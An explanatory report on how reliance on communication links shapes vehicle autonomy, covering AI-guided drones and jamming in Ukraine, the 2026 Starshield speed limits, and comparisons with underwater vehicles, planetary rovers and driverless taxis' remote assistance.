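A drone that hits half the time would pass the test half the time, and one that hits 90 percent of the time would pass 97 percent of the time. Six passes suggest that these drones hit a moving vehicle more often than they miss, at least on a test range, but don't confirm the hit rate of 70 to 80 percent in combat.

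### From prototypes to common equipment

In 2024 Ukraine bought its first 10,000 drones with this kind of software, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. That December, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and FPV drones. People steered all of them remotely. CSIS concluded in March 2025 that autonomous drones, meaning machines that pursue a goal largely unsupervised in unpredictable conditions, had not yet reached the battlefield.

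The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) also concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years called it "raw". It normally worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances, but it was mediocre on the small multirotors at the front and had trouble with moving targets. Both armies were instead focusing on drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect.

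The same study describes an exception to its main finding, a Russian drone that reportedly navigated by the terrain, chose its own targets and could strike without an operator's approval. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in tests, which is few compared with the millions of FPV drones but more than a laboratory experiment.

Early in 2026, Kostiuk and colleagues found that people still made the lethal decisions. Machine vision guided drones over the last few hundred metres, and AI was otherwise used mainly to sort data faster. The researchers drew on interviews with soldiers and companies, and they warn that tactical lessons about drones can become outdated within weeks. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts described much the same situation in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Drones could navigate,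 recognise objects and home in on them, but the interviewees knew of no weapon that reliably did the whole job. One developer in Ukraine's National Guard disagreed slightly, saying that both armies already had the capability but didn't use it widely.

By the second half of 2026, a considerable share of modern Ukrainian drones could lock on to a marked target, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst and former drone operator in Ukraine's 413th drone regiment (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). One of them, the Hornet, communicates with its operator through the Starlink satellite network but can lose the signal in a steep dive or a sharp turn. It then finishes the attack by itself. Zhluktenko stressed that the operator still chooses the target.

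The defence ministry says that hits with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September 2026. It gave no starting figure, so the increase could be from a few hundred hits or many thousands. Zhluktenko's description also lacks exact numbers, but it is better evidence that the technology has spread because it comes from a unit that uses the drones.

Ukraine may also be moving towards area search. In June 2026, Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* carried the ministry's description of its drones for attacks up to 200 kilometres behind the front. An operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map. The onboard system then navigates by the terrain, looks for military equipment, marks a target and dives on it. The description doesn't mention anyone approving the particular target. However, the ministry said in September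 that a person decides whether to use the weapon. Both statements can be true if that decision is the choice to send the drone to that square.

Iryna Terekh, head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, said that her company's drones correct their final approach by comparing the view with a map. In InternetUA's *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* (2026), she said that the company works with people both in and on the loop, and that a person should make the final decision. But her system is meant to handle long losses of contact, during which a person on the loop cannot intervene.

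On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this drone and several others, and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) adds that the drone was heading for the petrol station when it hit a wall, and that debris caused the deaths. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this type.

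Both articles report on the same New York Times investigation, so they don't confirm each other. The investigation relies heavily on Ukrainian officials, although independent specialists also examined wreckage. The Insider reports that operators had directed the drone towards a particular place. They appear to have chosen where it would attack and left the final choice to the software. Some headlines nonetheless called the drone "fully autonomous", including *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

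Beskrestnov names four Russian drones that use such technology, including the Lancet and versions of the long-range Geran. He has access to captured equipment, but he also works for a government that wants tighter sanctions on the electronics inside that equipment. He separates what the drones can already do from what Russia is still training them to do, such as telling one type of warehouse from another.

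A person still flies most drones in Ukraine for most of the way. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes a pilot flying the drone manually toward the target, then a neural network (software that learns from examples) steering the last part.

### Mistakes after the operator has let go

The main objection to letting software choose targets is that it may choose the wrong ones. Much of the reassurance that it won't comes from manufacturers. Merlin Hipp, who founded the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its software identified Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty and would soon match the best pilots. An anonymous officer in Ukraine's drone forces told the publication that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. Although the training data included plenty of footage of Russian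 tanks in fields, the software overlooked many of them.

These two accounts don't directly contradict each other, because Hipp's percentage is a score the software displays beside an object it has detected, while the officer was talking about objects it hadn't detected. A score of 80 percent also doesn't mean that 80 percent of such identifications are right, and someone would have to check them to find out how many are.

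A drone is wasted if its software misses a tank, but a false match can kill the wrong people. Even a low rate of false matches is serious where military vehicles are rare. Suppose 10 military trucks and 490 civilian vehicles use a road, and the software recognises 9 of the military trucks but also misidentifies 2 percent of the civilian vehicles as military trucks. It will report 9 correct matches and about 10 false ones, so a drone that strikes the first match it finds is slightly more likely to hit a civilian vehicle than a military truck.

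The usual reply is that a person can choose an area with few civilians. With the same software, an area containing 10 military trucks and 10 civilian vehicles would produce only one false match in about every five searches. This approach works well for a trench line or a closed military airfield, but it doesn't help much on a highway or in a city such as Zaporizhzhia. It works best in the air, where Ukraine uses drones to intercept other drones, because the targets have nobody on board. Ukraine's defence ministry says it can automate up to 95 percent of the interception process, with the operator only choosing the target.

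People make mistakes, as supporters also point out, especially when they are tired and looking at a coarse picture, but the software often has to work with the same picture. An inexpensive camera might spread 640 pixels over a 90-degree view. At 500 metres each pixel covers about 1.6 metres, so a six-metre vehicle seen from the side is about four pixels long. This may explain why the sources disagree about range. CSIS reports that software can typically recognise targets a kilometre away in combat, while the manufacturer who spoke to the Institute for the Study of War said FPV cameras couldn't support this at 500 metres. A better camera would extend the range, but good ones are expensive, and these aircraft usually make only one flight.

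Decoys and disguises are another problem for recognition software. Both armies put out inflatable tanks and dummy guns. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can tell them from real equipment by their shape, surface and heat, but CSIS lists decoys among the things that confuse both recognition software and human operators. Russian forces have painted vehicles with zebra-like stripes, and they put different paint and tyres on their aircraft after Ukrainian drones attacked several air bases in June 2025. This suggests that they take the software seriously, but it doesn't show whether the paint works. Developers retrain the software on new pictures, so it may fail against a new disguise until they have collected enough pictures of it.

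Bad weather affects both recognition and navigation, because fog and rain hide the target and snow can make the ground look different from the stored satellite images. Heat-sensing cameras help at night but cost more. Beskrestnov says terrain matching can also work in the dark, because drones can use lit highways as landmarks, and he thinks Ukraine may have to reconsider its blackout rules. Hipp expects his software to cope with smoke and bad weather soon, but he has a commercial interest in it.

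The target can also change after the pilot has marked it. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Newer software that recognises the type of vehicle should be less likely to switch targets. But it would still follow the vehicle after its crew had climbed out to surrender, or after an ambulance had stopped next to it. Locking on later leaves less time for such changes, but the drone then has to keep its radio link working closer to the jammer.

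The longer a drone flies without a link, the more can go wrong. Oleksandr Kovalenko, a Ukrainian military analyst, told the news outlet UNN (republished by InternetUA) that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. He expects operators to remain necessary for years. In his description, the operator first guides the drone to the right area, and it searches by itself only if contact then fails. This limits the unsupervised part of the flight but requires a link that works for most of the journey.

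## Can cables and new satellite links keep the operator in control?

Jamming has pushed engineers to improve the data link as well as the onboard software. If the link holds until the end of the flight, the pilot can steer all the way to the target and call off the attack at the last moment, so there is less reason to automate those tasks. The main alternatives to an ordinary radio link are a fibre-optic cable, a second aircraft that relays the signal, and a terminal that communicates with satellites in low orbit.

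### Flying on a cable

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of thin glass fibre that unwinds as the drone flies. Devices at both ends convert electrical signals into pulses of light and back, so the same fibre carries commands to the drone and video to the operator. Because the spool is on the drone, the drone doesn't have to drag the fibre, which comes to rest on the ground or in the trees.

A jammer can't add noise to light inside a glass fibre. Hills and the horizon don't block the signal either, so the drone can fly just above the ground or descend behind a building without losing contact. The signal also weakens slowly. At the best wavelengths, less than 5 percent of the light is lost per kilometre, so about 40 percent remains after 20 kilometres. A radio signal in open space is only one four-hundredth as strong at 20 kilometres as at one. The fibre can carry far more data than video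 needs, so the pilot can have a sharp picture until impact.

The main cost is weight. Standard fibre is about a quarter of a millimetre thick with its plastic coating and weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre, so 20 kilometres of it weigh 1.4 kilograms, not counting the spool. The power that a multirotor needs to hover rises faster than its mass:

P ∝ m^1.5

where P is the power and m the total mass. Adding 1.4 kilograms to a 5-kilogram drone raises its mass by 28 percent and the power by about 45 percent, which cuts the hovering time on the same battery by nearly a third. The load gets lighter as the fibre unwinds, but the drone still has to give up some payload or range.

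The fibre limits the total distance the drone can fly as well as its distance from the pilot. A drone that circles for 5 kilometres while the pilot searches uses 5 kilometres of fibre. If it turns back, it may catch its propellers in fibre it has already laid, so most of these flights are one-way. Branches and power lines can snag the fibre, and passing vehicles or explosions can cut it. A break ends the link in both directions at once, leaving the drone out of control unless it has some onboard guidance.

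Cables have spread despite these drawbacks. Fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard was using in September 2026, up from about 20 percent, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

The figure covers one service and counts drones used, not targets hit, so it doesn't show that cables work better than onboard guidance. But many modern Ukrainian drones could already lock on to a target by then, and the Guard still relied mostly on drones that keep the pilot connected. Cables take up more of the pilot's time, because someone has to fly the drone from launch to impact without terminal guidance to help at the end.

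### Relay aircraft

A relay aircraft receives the pilot's commands, retransmits them to the drone and sends the drone's video back. The DC-130 that accompanied the Lightning Bug carried both the operator and the radio, while a modern relay can be a small uncrewed aircraft carrying only the radio.

Relays are most useful for getting past the horizon. By the radio-horizon formula, a pilot with an antenna 5 metres above flat ground loses contact with a drone flying at 10 metres once it is about 22 kilometres away. A relay at 1,000 metres can be up to 139 kilometres from the pilot and 143 kilometres from the drone, which extends the theoretical limit to about 280 kilometres. In practice, weak transmitters and hills make the range much shorter.

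A relay helps less against jamming. In the earlier example, the target and its jammer were 10 kilometres from the pilot, and the jamming was about 1,050 times as strong as the pilot's signal when the drone was 300 metres from the target. A relay halfway along the route, transmitting with the same power, would reduce that ratio to about 245. A relay one kilometre from the target would reduce it to about five, but the relay itself would then receive jamming 81 times as strong as the pilot's signal.

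The relay therefore needs an antenna that mostly picks up signals from the pilot's direction, or a different frequency for that part of the link. Height also exposes it to more jammers and to enemy air defences. If a relay shared by several drones crashes, all their pilots lose contact at once.

### Satellites in low orbit

Drones that fly far behind the front can use satellites as relays, as the Predator did. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, has thousands of satellites about 550 kilometres up. They orbit much lower than the Predator's geostationary satellites, so the signal delay is short enough for a pilot to steer by live video.

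Starlink is also hard to jam from the ground. Its terminals receive mainly through a narrow beam pointed at a satellite, whereas the earlier calculations assumed antennas that receive equally well from all directions. If the antenna is a thousand times less sensitive towards the ground, a jammer there needs a thousand times as much power to have the same effect. Jamming the satellites instead requires tracking many moving targets, because each satellite passes out of view within minutes and the terminal switches to another.

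Russia has tried to jam Starlink, according to earlier coverage linked in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). In September 2026 Russia was mass-producing equipment for this purpose, although analysts thought the equipment's abilities were overstated. Musk's claim that Starlink is "the only system that cannot be jammed or blown up ...", quoted by Kelty (2026) in *Elon Musk admits closing Starlink 'loophole' in rant against 'warmongers'*, is a little too strong.

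The Ukrainian military flies many of its drones through Starshield, a more heavily encrypted version of Starlink that SpaceX developed for governments. Starshield uses the Starlink satellites, and the Pentagon is its biggest customer. The drones include what Ukrainians call middle-strike drones, which attack supply lines, depots and air defences roughly 50 to 300 kilometres away. The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026) reports that large multirotors carrying supplies to the front and some of the fast interceptors that chase Russian drones also use the network.

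Russian forces also used Starlink until early 2026, when SpaceX took steps to stop them. Musk said those steps had worked. Russia is building its own satellite network, but The Insider reported in September that sixteen of the satellites had failed to reach their working altitude on schedule. Ukraine says it has hit a rocket centre linked to the network's development.

Even sixteen working satellites would not provide a continuous link. If a satellite orbiting at 550 kilometres must be at least 25 degrees above a user's horizon, it serves a circle about 1,900 kilometres across, or half a percent of the Earth's surface, and each user can reach it for less than five minutes per pass. Sixteen would cover less than a tenth of the Earth at any moment. Covering all of it would take nearly 200 if the circles didn't overlap, and more in practice because they have to. A satellite network that keeps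 a pilot in control is therefore much harder to replace than a radio or a spool of fibre.

### The speed limit of October 2026

In October 2026 Ukraine's satellite link changed overnight while its aircraft stayed the same, so the change was an unplanned test of how much control depended on the link.

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit* gives a chronology from the Ukrainian side. Before 14 October, Starshield terminals stayed connected at speeds approaching 470 kilometres per hour. At 1:43 that morning, operators found that the terminals cut out above 60 kilometres per hour. By 8:13 in the evening, the limit had risen to 161 kilometres per hour (100 miles per hour). Civilian users had already faced a similar limit. Georgy Trishkin, a spaceflight commentator, told The Insider that in 2025 ordinary Starlink stopped working on drones flying faster than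 160 kilometres per hour.

Ukraine's defence minister announced on 24 October that full Starlink service was back. The ministry had recorded stable connections at more than 400 kilometres per hour, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026), an Associated Press story.

The speed limit soon returned. On 12 November, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that connections were again failing above 161 kilometres per hour and that units had recorded several days of disruption along the whole front and over occupied territory (Reuters, *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*, 2026). By 27 November, the limit applied only over Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, a senior member of the Ukrainian military told the Kyiv Independent. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena,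 2026) adds that Zelensky had described the limit in similar terms to the BBC.

### Twenty seconds without a pilot

On the first day, Ukraine's 7th Corps in the south-east reported that drones flying at only 110 to 120 kilometres per hour were losing their connections for 10 to 20 seconds. At 115 kilometres per hour, a drone flies roughly 320 to 640 metres in that time without a pilot in control. The drones kept flying, but they were harder to control, and at least one unit cancelled some missions.

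By the working rule given earlier, an outage does more harm when the task allows less time. A 20-second outage does little harm while a drone is cruising over open fields, because the autopilot keeps it level and the pilot can correct its course afterwards. The same outage does much more harm near the target, since a drone at this speed covers the last 500 metres in about 16 seconds and could be without a link for the entire final approach.

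The dropouts occurred well below the 160 kilometres per hour limit that officials first announced. UNITED24 Media's explanation is that the limit that morning was actually 60, and that terminals lost their connection only two or three minutes after exceeding it. A drone at 115 kilometres per hour would have flown 4 to 6 kilometres by then, which made it hard for crews to tell what speed had triggered the cutoff. This doesn't explain why the connection came back after 10 to 20 seconds. Zelensky said that drones that exceeded the later limit lost contact completely after about two minutes and were lost.

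Pilots could keep the link by flying more slowly, but NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports the corps' warning that slower drones are easier to shoot down. Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026) reports that some of the most-used drones could fly at only half their previous speed. A drone slowed from 320 to 160 kilometres per hour takes 75 minutes instead of 37.5 to cross 200 kilometres, which gives air defences twice as long to find it. Some middle-strike drones also have to reach a high speed at launch, and an unstable link could prevent them from taking off.

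For interceptor pilots, the speed limit was almost as bad as losing the link completely, because interceptors couldn't slow down and still catch their targets. A jet-powered drone flying at 400 kilometres per hour pulls 4 kilometres further ahead every minute of an interceptor limited to 160.

Forces that didn't need a fast-moving satellite terminal noticed SpaceX's speed curbs much less. NV's *What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes* (2026) quotes an Azov brigade officer who reported "certain limitations" for mobile equipment and none for fixed positions.

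| User | Link | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions | Satellite | None reported |
| FPV drones at the front | Mostly radio or cable | None reported |
| Drones attacking refineries inside Russia | Other means, since Starlink doesn't work there | None expected |
| Middle-strike drones | Satellite | Dropouts, losses and cancelled missions |
| Fast interceptors | Satellite | Contact lost above the limit |

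This pattern is good evidence that the change in the link caused the loss of control, because a fault in the aircraft would not have followed it. The trouble began abruptly, affected the vehicles that depended on fast satellite terminals, ended when service returned and started again when the limit came back.

The effect on the war is harder to measure. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, says successful strikes fell significantly on the first day, but gives no numbers. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, said in October that the limit had affected military operations only briefly and that civilians suffered more from it. In late November, one of Myronyshena's military sources described extremely high drone losses on some missions. These accounts cover different weeks and kinds of units, so they can all be true.

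Zelensky also blamed the speed limit for Russian jet-powered drones getting through to electrical substations. It probably contributed, but Russia was also launching far more of them. Cook quotes Ukraine's prime minister as saying Russia was on track to launch up to 6,500 in November, 12 times as many as in August, which implies an August total of about 540. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reports that some air defence units were intercepting around 80 percent. Even if every unit had intercepted 80 percent in both months, the number getting through would have risen from about 110 to as many as 1,300. Ukraine hasn't published interception rates for similar attacks with and without the speed limit, which would be needed to isolate its effect.

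### Who ordered it?

Accounts conflict over who imposed the limit. On 15 October two US officials and a Western official said the order came from inside the White House. Defence Department leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters story. A senior US official replied that President Donald Trump had never made such a request. The White House did not answer questions about whether anyone else there had.

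Musk said the same day that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limit on its speed is up to the military or the president. But people familiar with the matter told CBS News that a decision by Musk had led to the restrictions (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*).

Senior members of the administration also contradicted one another. By 24 October, Trump had denied making the decision and said Musk should not be blamed, Vice President JD Vance had hinted that the White House coordinated with Musk, and the secretaries of state and defence had denied that the administration was involved at all.

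Musk gave another explanation that day. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, quotes him as saying that Ukraine had violated the civilian service's terms by using it for offensive strikes. "That loophole was closed last week," he said. Ukrainian officials disputed his account, AP reported in *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026).

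Musk's explanation doesn't fit the other evidence well. It concerns civilian Starlink, but Ukrainian officials were complaining about Starshield, which Musk called a different system. If Trishkin is right, civilian terminals had already stopped working on fast drones the year before, so it isn't clear what SpaceX closed in October. Musk also said that the civilian service allows defensive use, but according to its published terms, SpaceX did not design or intend it for use in offensive or defensive weapons.

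US officials also told Ukraine that the cause was "technical difficulties", according to Zelensky in Militarnyi's *Signal Lost at 161 km/h* (2026). To check this, Ukraine sent cars with Starlink terminals into the European Union, where they stayed connected at 180 kilometres per hour or more. Zelensky concluded that the restriction was deliberate. The cars may not have carried the same military terminals as the drones, but a fault would still be unlikely to produce a limit of exactly 100 miles per hour, and less likely to do so twice.

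Some of the other accounts are compatible. An official could have asked for the limit and Musk could have agreed, so both sets of anonymous sources could be partly right. According to Zelensky, SpaceX told Ukraine in November that no restrictions were in place and again blamed a technical problem. Bellini (2026) reports in *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* that US senators were demanding to know who had ordered the limits.

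Whether the White House or SpaceX made the decision, someone outside the Ukrainian army could take away a pilot's control of a drone in flight without touching the drone. A network's owner can also block service far more selectively than a jammer can. The restriction depended on speed and, by late November, apparently on which side of the front the drone was on.

### What the users did next

At first, Ukrainian units mostly adapted to the limit by slowing down, cancelling missions or, in the words of the Azov officer, working around the problem. For air defence, Ukraine resorted to fighter aircraft and missiles. Zelensky told reporters that aircraft were shooting down about 55 to 60 percent of the jet-powered drones, but this put a heavy strain on old jets and a small number of pilots.

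Ukraine also tried to get the original link back. Zelensky appealed to Washington and SpaceX, and later thanked members of Congress, the State Department and Trump for their help in restoring it. European governments had some influence because they paid for many of the Starlink subscriptions. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly reminded Musk that his European customers were watching.

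Moving to another network is slower. Altman (2026), in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink*, reports that one large manufacturer was reconsidering its dependence within a week, but that every alternative had "massive drawbacks". Trishkin told The Insider that when drones leave Starlink's coverage near the Russian border, they already switch to other links, including mobile phone networks, using Russian SIM cards. Drones on those mobile networks depend on Russian infrastructure instead of an American company, and the Russian authorities can restrict their access.

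The remaining option is to have the vehicle do more tasks itself. Drones that attack refineries inside Russia already have to operate without Starlink, and Ukrainian companies were developing terrain matching and target recognition before October. There is no direct evidence yet that the speed limit accelerated this work. The first restriction lasted ten days, which is too short for a manufacturer to develop, test and produce a new guidance system, so anything that appeared in November was probably already under way.

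Problems with one drone model suggest that onboard systems were not yet an adequate substitute. Fire Point says it designs its drones to cope with long losses of contact, yet one of Myronyshena's sources said its FP-2, a middle-strike drone, was among the drones significantly affected by the limit. The source didn't say whether the affected drones carried Fire Point's latest guidance. They may also have been attacking moving targets, for which a stored map is little help.

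Ukraine still plans to rely on the network. Its Starshield contract ends in 2027, and the government wants to start talks on renewing it, according to h.ua's *Зеленський повідомив про нові системні обмеження швидкості Starshield в Україні* (2026). This fits Altman's finding that the alternatives are poor. Continued reliance also gives manufacturers a reason to develop onboard guidance even if service returns to normal, since they can't know when it will next be limited.

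## What do vehicles under water, in space and on public roads show?

In Ukraine, jamming, enemy fire and cost all favoured onboard control at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from bad links alone. Research submersibles, Mars rovers and taxis help separate these causes because nobody jams them and their links differ enormously. Submersibles and rovers have poor links and largely steer themselves, as they would if poor communication were the main reason for automating a vehicle. Taxis do not fit that explanation, because computers drive them even where mobile networks are fast.

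### Radio, sound and cable under water

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A wave falls to 37 percent of its original strength at a depth of roughly

δ ≈ 250 / √f

where δ is in metres and f is the wave's frequency in hertz. At 100 million hertz, about the frequency of FM radio, δ is 2.5 centimetres. Navies reach submerged submarines at around 20,000 hertz, where δ is 1.8 metres, but at that frequency they can send only slow text. A small vehicle also can't carry the huge antenna it would need to reply.

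Vehicles without a cable therefore communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. If a vehicle is 10 kilometres away, a message and its reply take

2 × 10,000 / 1,500 ≈ 13 seconds

An underwater survey vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 20 metres in the roughly 13 seconds a reply can take. Even at a range of 2 kilometres, a reply takes about as long as one from the Moon.

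Sound also carries little data. As a rule of thumb, the distance in kilometres multiplied by the data rate in thousands of bits per second rarely exceeds 40, so a 10-kilometre link usually carries no more than about 4,000 bits per second. The small, jerky video in the ITU's estimate for aircraft needs 50 times that rate. A compressed 40-kilobyte photograph would take 80 seconds to send. Echoes from the surface and seabed often make the link worse.

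A cable solves both problems. Pilots on a ship steer tethered submersibles by live video and use the vehicles' mechanical arms to turn valves or collect samples. The signal takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second to travel down 3 kilometres of cable and back. Most of these cables also supply power, so the vehicle can work for days. But the ship has to stay close by, the current drags on the cable, and the cable can break. Japan lost the submersible Kaikō, which had reached the deepest part of the ocean, when a cable snapped in 2003.

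Untethered underwater vehicles mostly follow a stored route. They navigate by dead reckoning, often measuring their speed by bouncing sound off the seabed, much as the Lightning Bug bounced radar off the ground. Ocean gliders surface every few hours to report by satellite and collect new instructions, and a submerged vehicle can send short messages by sound. MahmoudZadeh, Powers and Bairam Zadeh (2020) therefore slightly overstate the limits when they write in *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles* that low bandwidth and limited autonomy let these vehicles exchange data with an operator only before and after a mission.

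A vehicle under ice can't surface, so it has to deal with any fault by itself. British researchers lost their Autosub2 under an Antarctic ice shelf in 2005. MahmoudZadeh and colleagues also report that most operators still keep close control of vehicles that could complete a mission unsupervised, even though supervision is expensive. The risk of losing a vehicle may help explain why.

Engineers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts built one vehicle, Nereus, to work with or without a remote pilot. It surveyed large areas untethered, following a programmed route. For close work, the crew attached an optical fibre about as thin as a hair, and a pilot steered by video. Nereus reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench, nearly 11 kilometres down, on such a fibre in 2009. If the fibre broke, the vehicle could return to the surface by itself. Nereus was thus remotely piloted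 when it had a good link and navigated autonomously when it did not. But the work also differed, since mapping a plain takes less judgment than picking up a sample.

The Belgian and Dutch navies divide mine hunting in a similar way. They are buying a new class of ship, and Belgium received the first in 2025. The crew sends out an untethered vehicle to search the seabed with sonar. If the sonar shows something suspicious, the crew sends a smaller vehicle on a fibre-optic cable to inspect it by camera, and can then send another to destroy it. The cable keeps a person in the loop when a mine is destroyed, while the long, repetitive search needs no live link.

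### Driving on the Moon

The Soviet Union landed the rover Lunokhod 1 on the Moon in 1970 and Lunokhod 2 in 1973. A crew of five in Crimea drove them using television images, and signals took about 2.6 seconds to make the round trip.

The wait between pictures was a bigger problem than the signal delay. The navigation cameras sent one frame every 3 to 21 seconds, depending on the setting. At the lower of its two speeds, about 0.8 kilometres per hour, a rover moved 0.6 metres during the 2.6-second round-trip signal delay, but 4.7 metres between frames sent 21 seconds apart. The crew could cope because the surroundings did not move and the rover could stop at any time. Sensors also stopped it automatically if it tilted too far. Lunokhod 2 covered about 39 kilometres in four months, a record for driving beyond Earth until NASA's Opportunity passed it on Mars in 2014.

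Mellinkoff and Bailey (2017), in *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations*, measured how much a delay of this length slows a search. They scattered painted rocks in a crater-like bowl in Colorado. Operators in a tent steered a small rover by video until they found a rock with a particular colour and symbol. The search took about two and a half times as long with a delay of 2.6 seconds as with a delay of 0.4 seconds or less. Only two people took part, in 44 trials, so the size of the effect is uncertain. However, delay also slowed people in the earlier experiments with mechanical arms.

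The researchers chose a delay of 2.6 seconds to represent the far side of the Moon, which has no direct line of sight to Earth. The true delay would be longer, because the relay satellite, which they assumed would be 65,000 kilometres beyond the Moon, adds about 0.9 seconds to the round trip.

The researchers concluded from a companion test with three operators that a searcher needs more than about five frames per second. The Lunokhod crews had driven with far fewer, but they moved slowly and could study each frame, whereas the Colorado operators were searching under time pressure.

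### Driving on Mars

Mellinkoff and Bailey put the communication delay for NASA's Curiosity rover at 8.6 to 40 minutes. This must be the round-trip time, because a signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars. If someone moved a rover 2 metres at a time and waited 20 minutes for each new picture, a 100-metre drive would take 50 moves and nearly 17 hours. In practice it would take weeks, because engineers exchange data with a rover only a few times a day, mostly through satellites orbiting Mars.

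Engineers therefore send a plan for a day or more of work. For a short drive, they can examine the latest pictures and specify every turn. For a longer drive, beyond the ground they can see clearly, they give the rover a destination, mark areas it must avoid, and leave the steering to its software. The rover photographs the ground ahead with two cameras, and its computer compares the pictures to measure the height of rocks and slopes. The software then tests many paths, rejects those on which the rover could get stuck or tip over, and picks an efficient one from the rest. It repeats this as the rover moves.

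Perseverance, which landed in 2021, does most of its driving this way. Its engineers reported in Science Robotics in 2023 that this software assessed 88 percent of the 17.7 kilometres the rover covered in its first Martian year. The rover once drove about 700 metres without anyone reviewing its path.

Opportunity had used such software for only 2.4 kilometres in 14 years, or about 5 percent of its total distance. Mars was no farther away in 2021 than in 2004, so the delay can't explain the difference. Perseverance has better cameras and an extra computer for processing images, which let it plan while it drives. According to NASA, it can cover up to 120 metres per hour this way, compared with about 20 for Curiosity. The delay gave engineers a reason to automate driving from the start, but they couldn't automate most of it until rovers could sense and compute fast enough.

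Some scientific choices have also moved on board. Since 2016, Curiosity has run software that picks rocks for its laser instrument to analyse before scientists have had time to see the pictures. A poor choice wastes only a few laser pulses, so scientists can let the software choose. In December 2025, engineers had an AI model on Earth plan the waypoints for two Perseverance drives. Human planners normally do this job on Earth too, so the slow link to Mars was not the reason for automating it.

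### Steering from orbit

Another way to shorten the delay is to move the operator closer to the vehicle. In 2013, astronauts on the International Space Station controlled NASA's K10 rover at a test site in California. According to Mellinkoff and Bailey, this was the first time anyone had controlled a vehicle on the ground from orbit, and the delay was 0.5 to 0.75 seconds.

The station is about 400 kilometres up, so a direct signal would reach it in little more than a thousandth of a second. Most of the delay presumably came from the geostationary satellites that relay the station's communications and from the equipment at each end.

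An astronaut orbiting Mars could in principle steer a rover with a similar delay and take back many of the tasks that rover software now performs. The trial in California showed that this can work, but engineers were nearby and the site posed no danger to the rover. Sending people to Mars orbit would also cost far more than improving the software. There is even less reason to control rovers from orbit around the Moon, because people on Earth have already driven rovers there.

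### How a driverless taxi gets help

Driverless taxis have far better communication links than any of these vehicles except the tethered submersibles. They also have remote staff, but the staff do little steering. Majstorović and colleagues call the usual arrangement remote assistance, in which the vehicle remains responsible for driving and a person helps when something unusual happens.

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate or test driverless vehicles how their remote staff work. All seven described remote assistance. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks do not accept steering, braking or acceleration commands from outside. Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent, replied that it had never used remote drivers because remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than remote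 assistance.

Waymo's letter describes a request for help roughly as follows:

1. The car's software encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstructed lane, and sends a request. It keeps control of the car.
2. The system passes the request to a free member of staff with the right certification.
3. That person answers a question or suggests a path around the obstacle.
4. The software checks the suggestion against the latest sensor readings, and follows, delays or rejects it.
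5. The member of staff returns to the pool and waits for a request from any car.

The exchange takes seconds. Waymo writes that in the vast majority of cases, the software resolves the problem before the person answers. In one of its examples, the car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Motional's cars typically stop first and send a proposed plan, which a person can approve or replace, for instance with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. A person who must approve the plan is in the loop for that manoeuvre, but the software can still reject the plan. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale has no level at which the computer can veto a person's advice in this way.

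Tesla is the main exception. Its remote staff can drive a car as a last resort, for example to move it out of a bad position without waiting for someone to arrive. The car must be stationary when they begin, and the software limits the car to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that moves a stranded car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

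The low speed limits compensate for delay, because in half a second a car travels 2.2 metres at 10 miles per hour but 14.5 metres at 65. Tesla did not disclose its actual delay.

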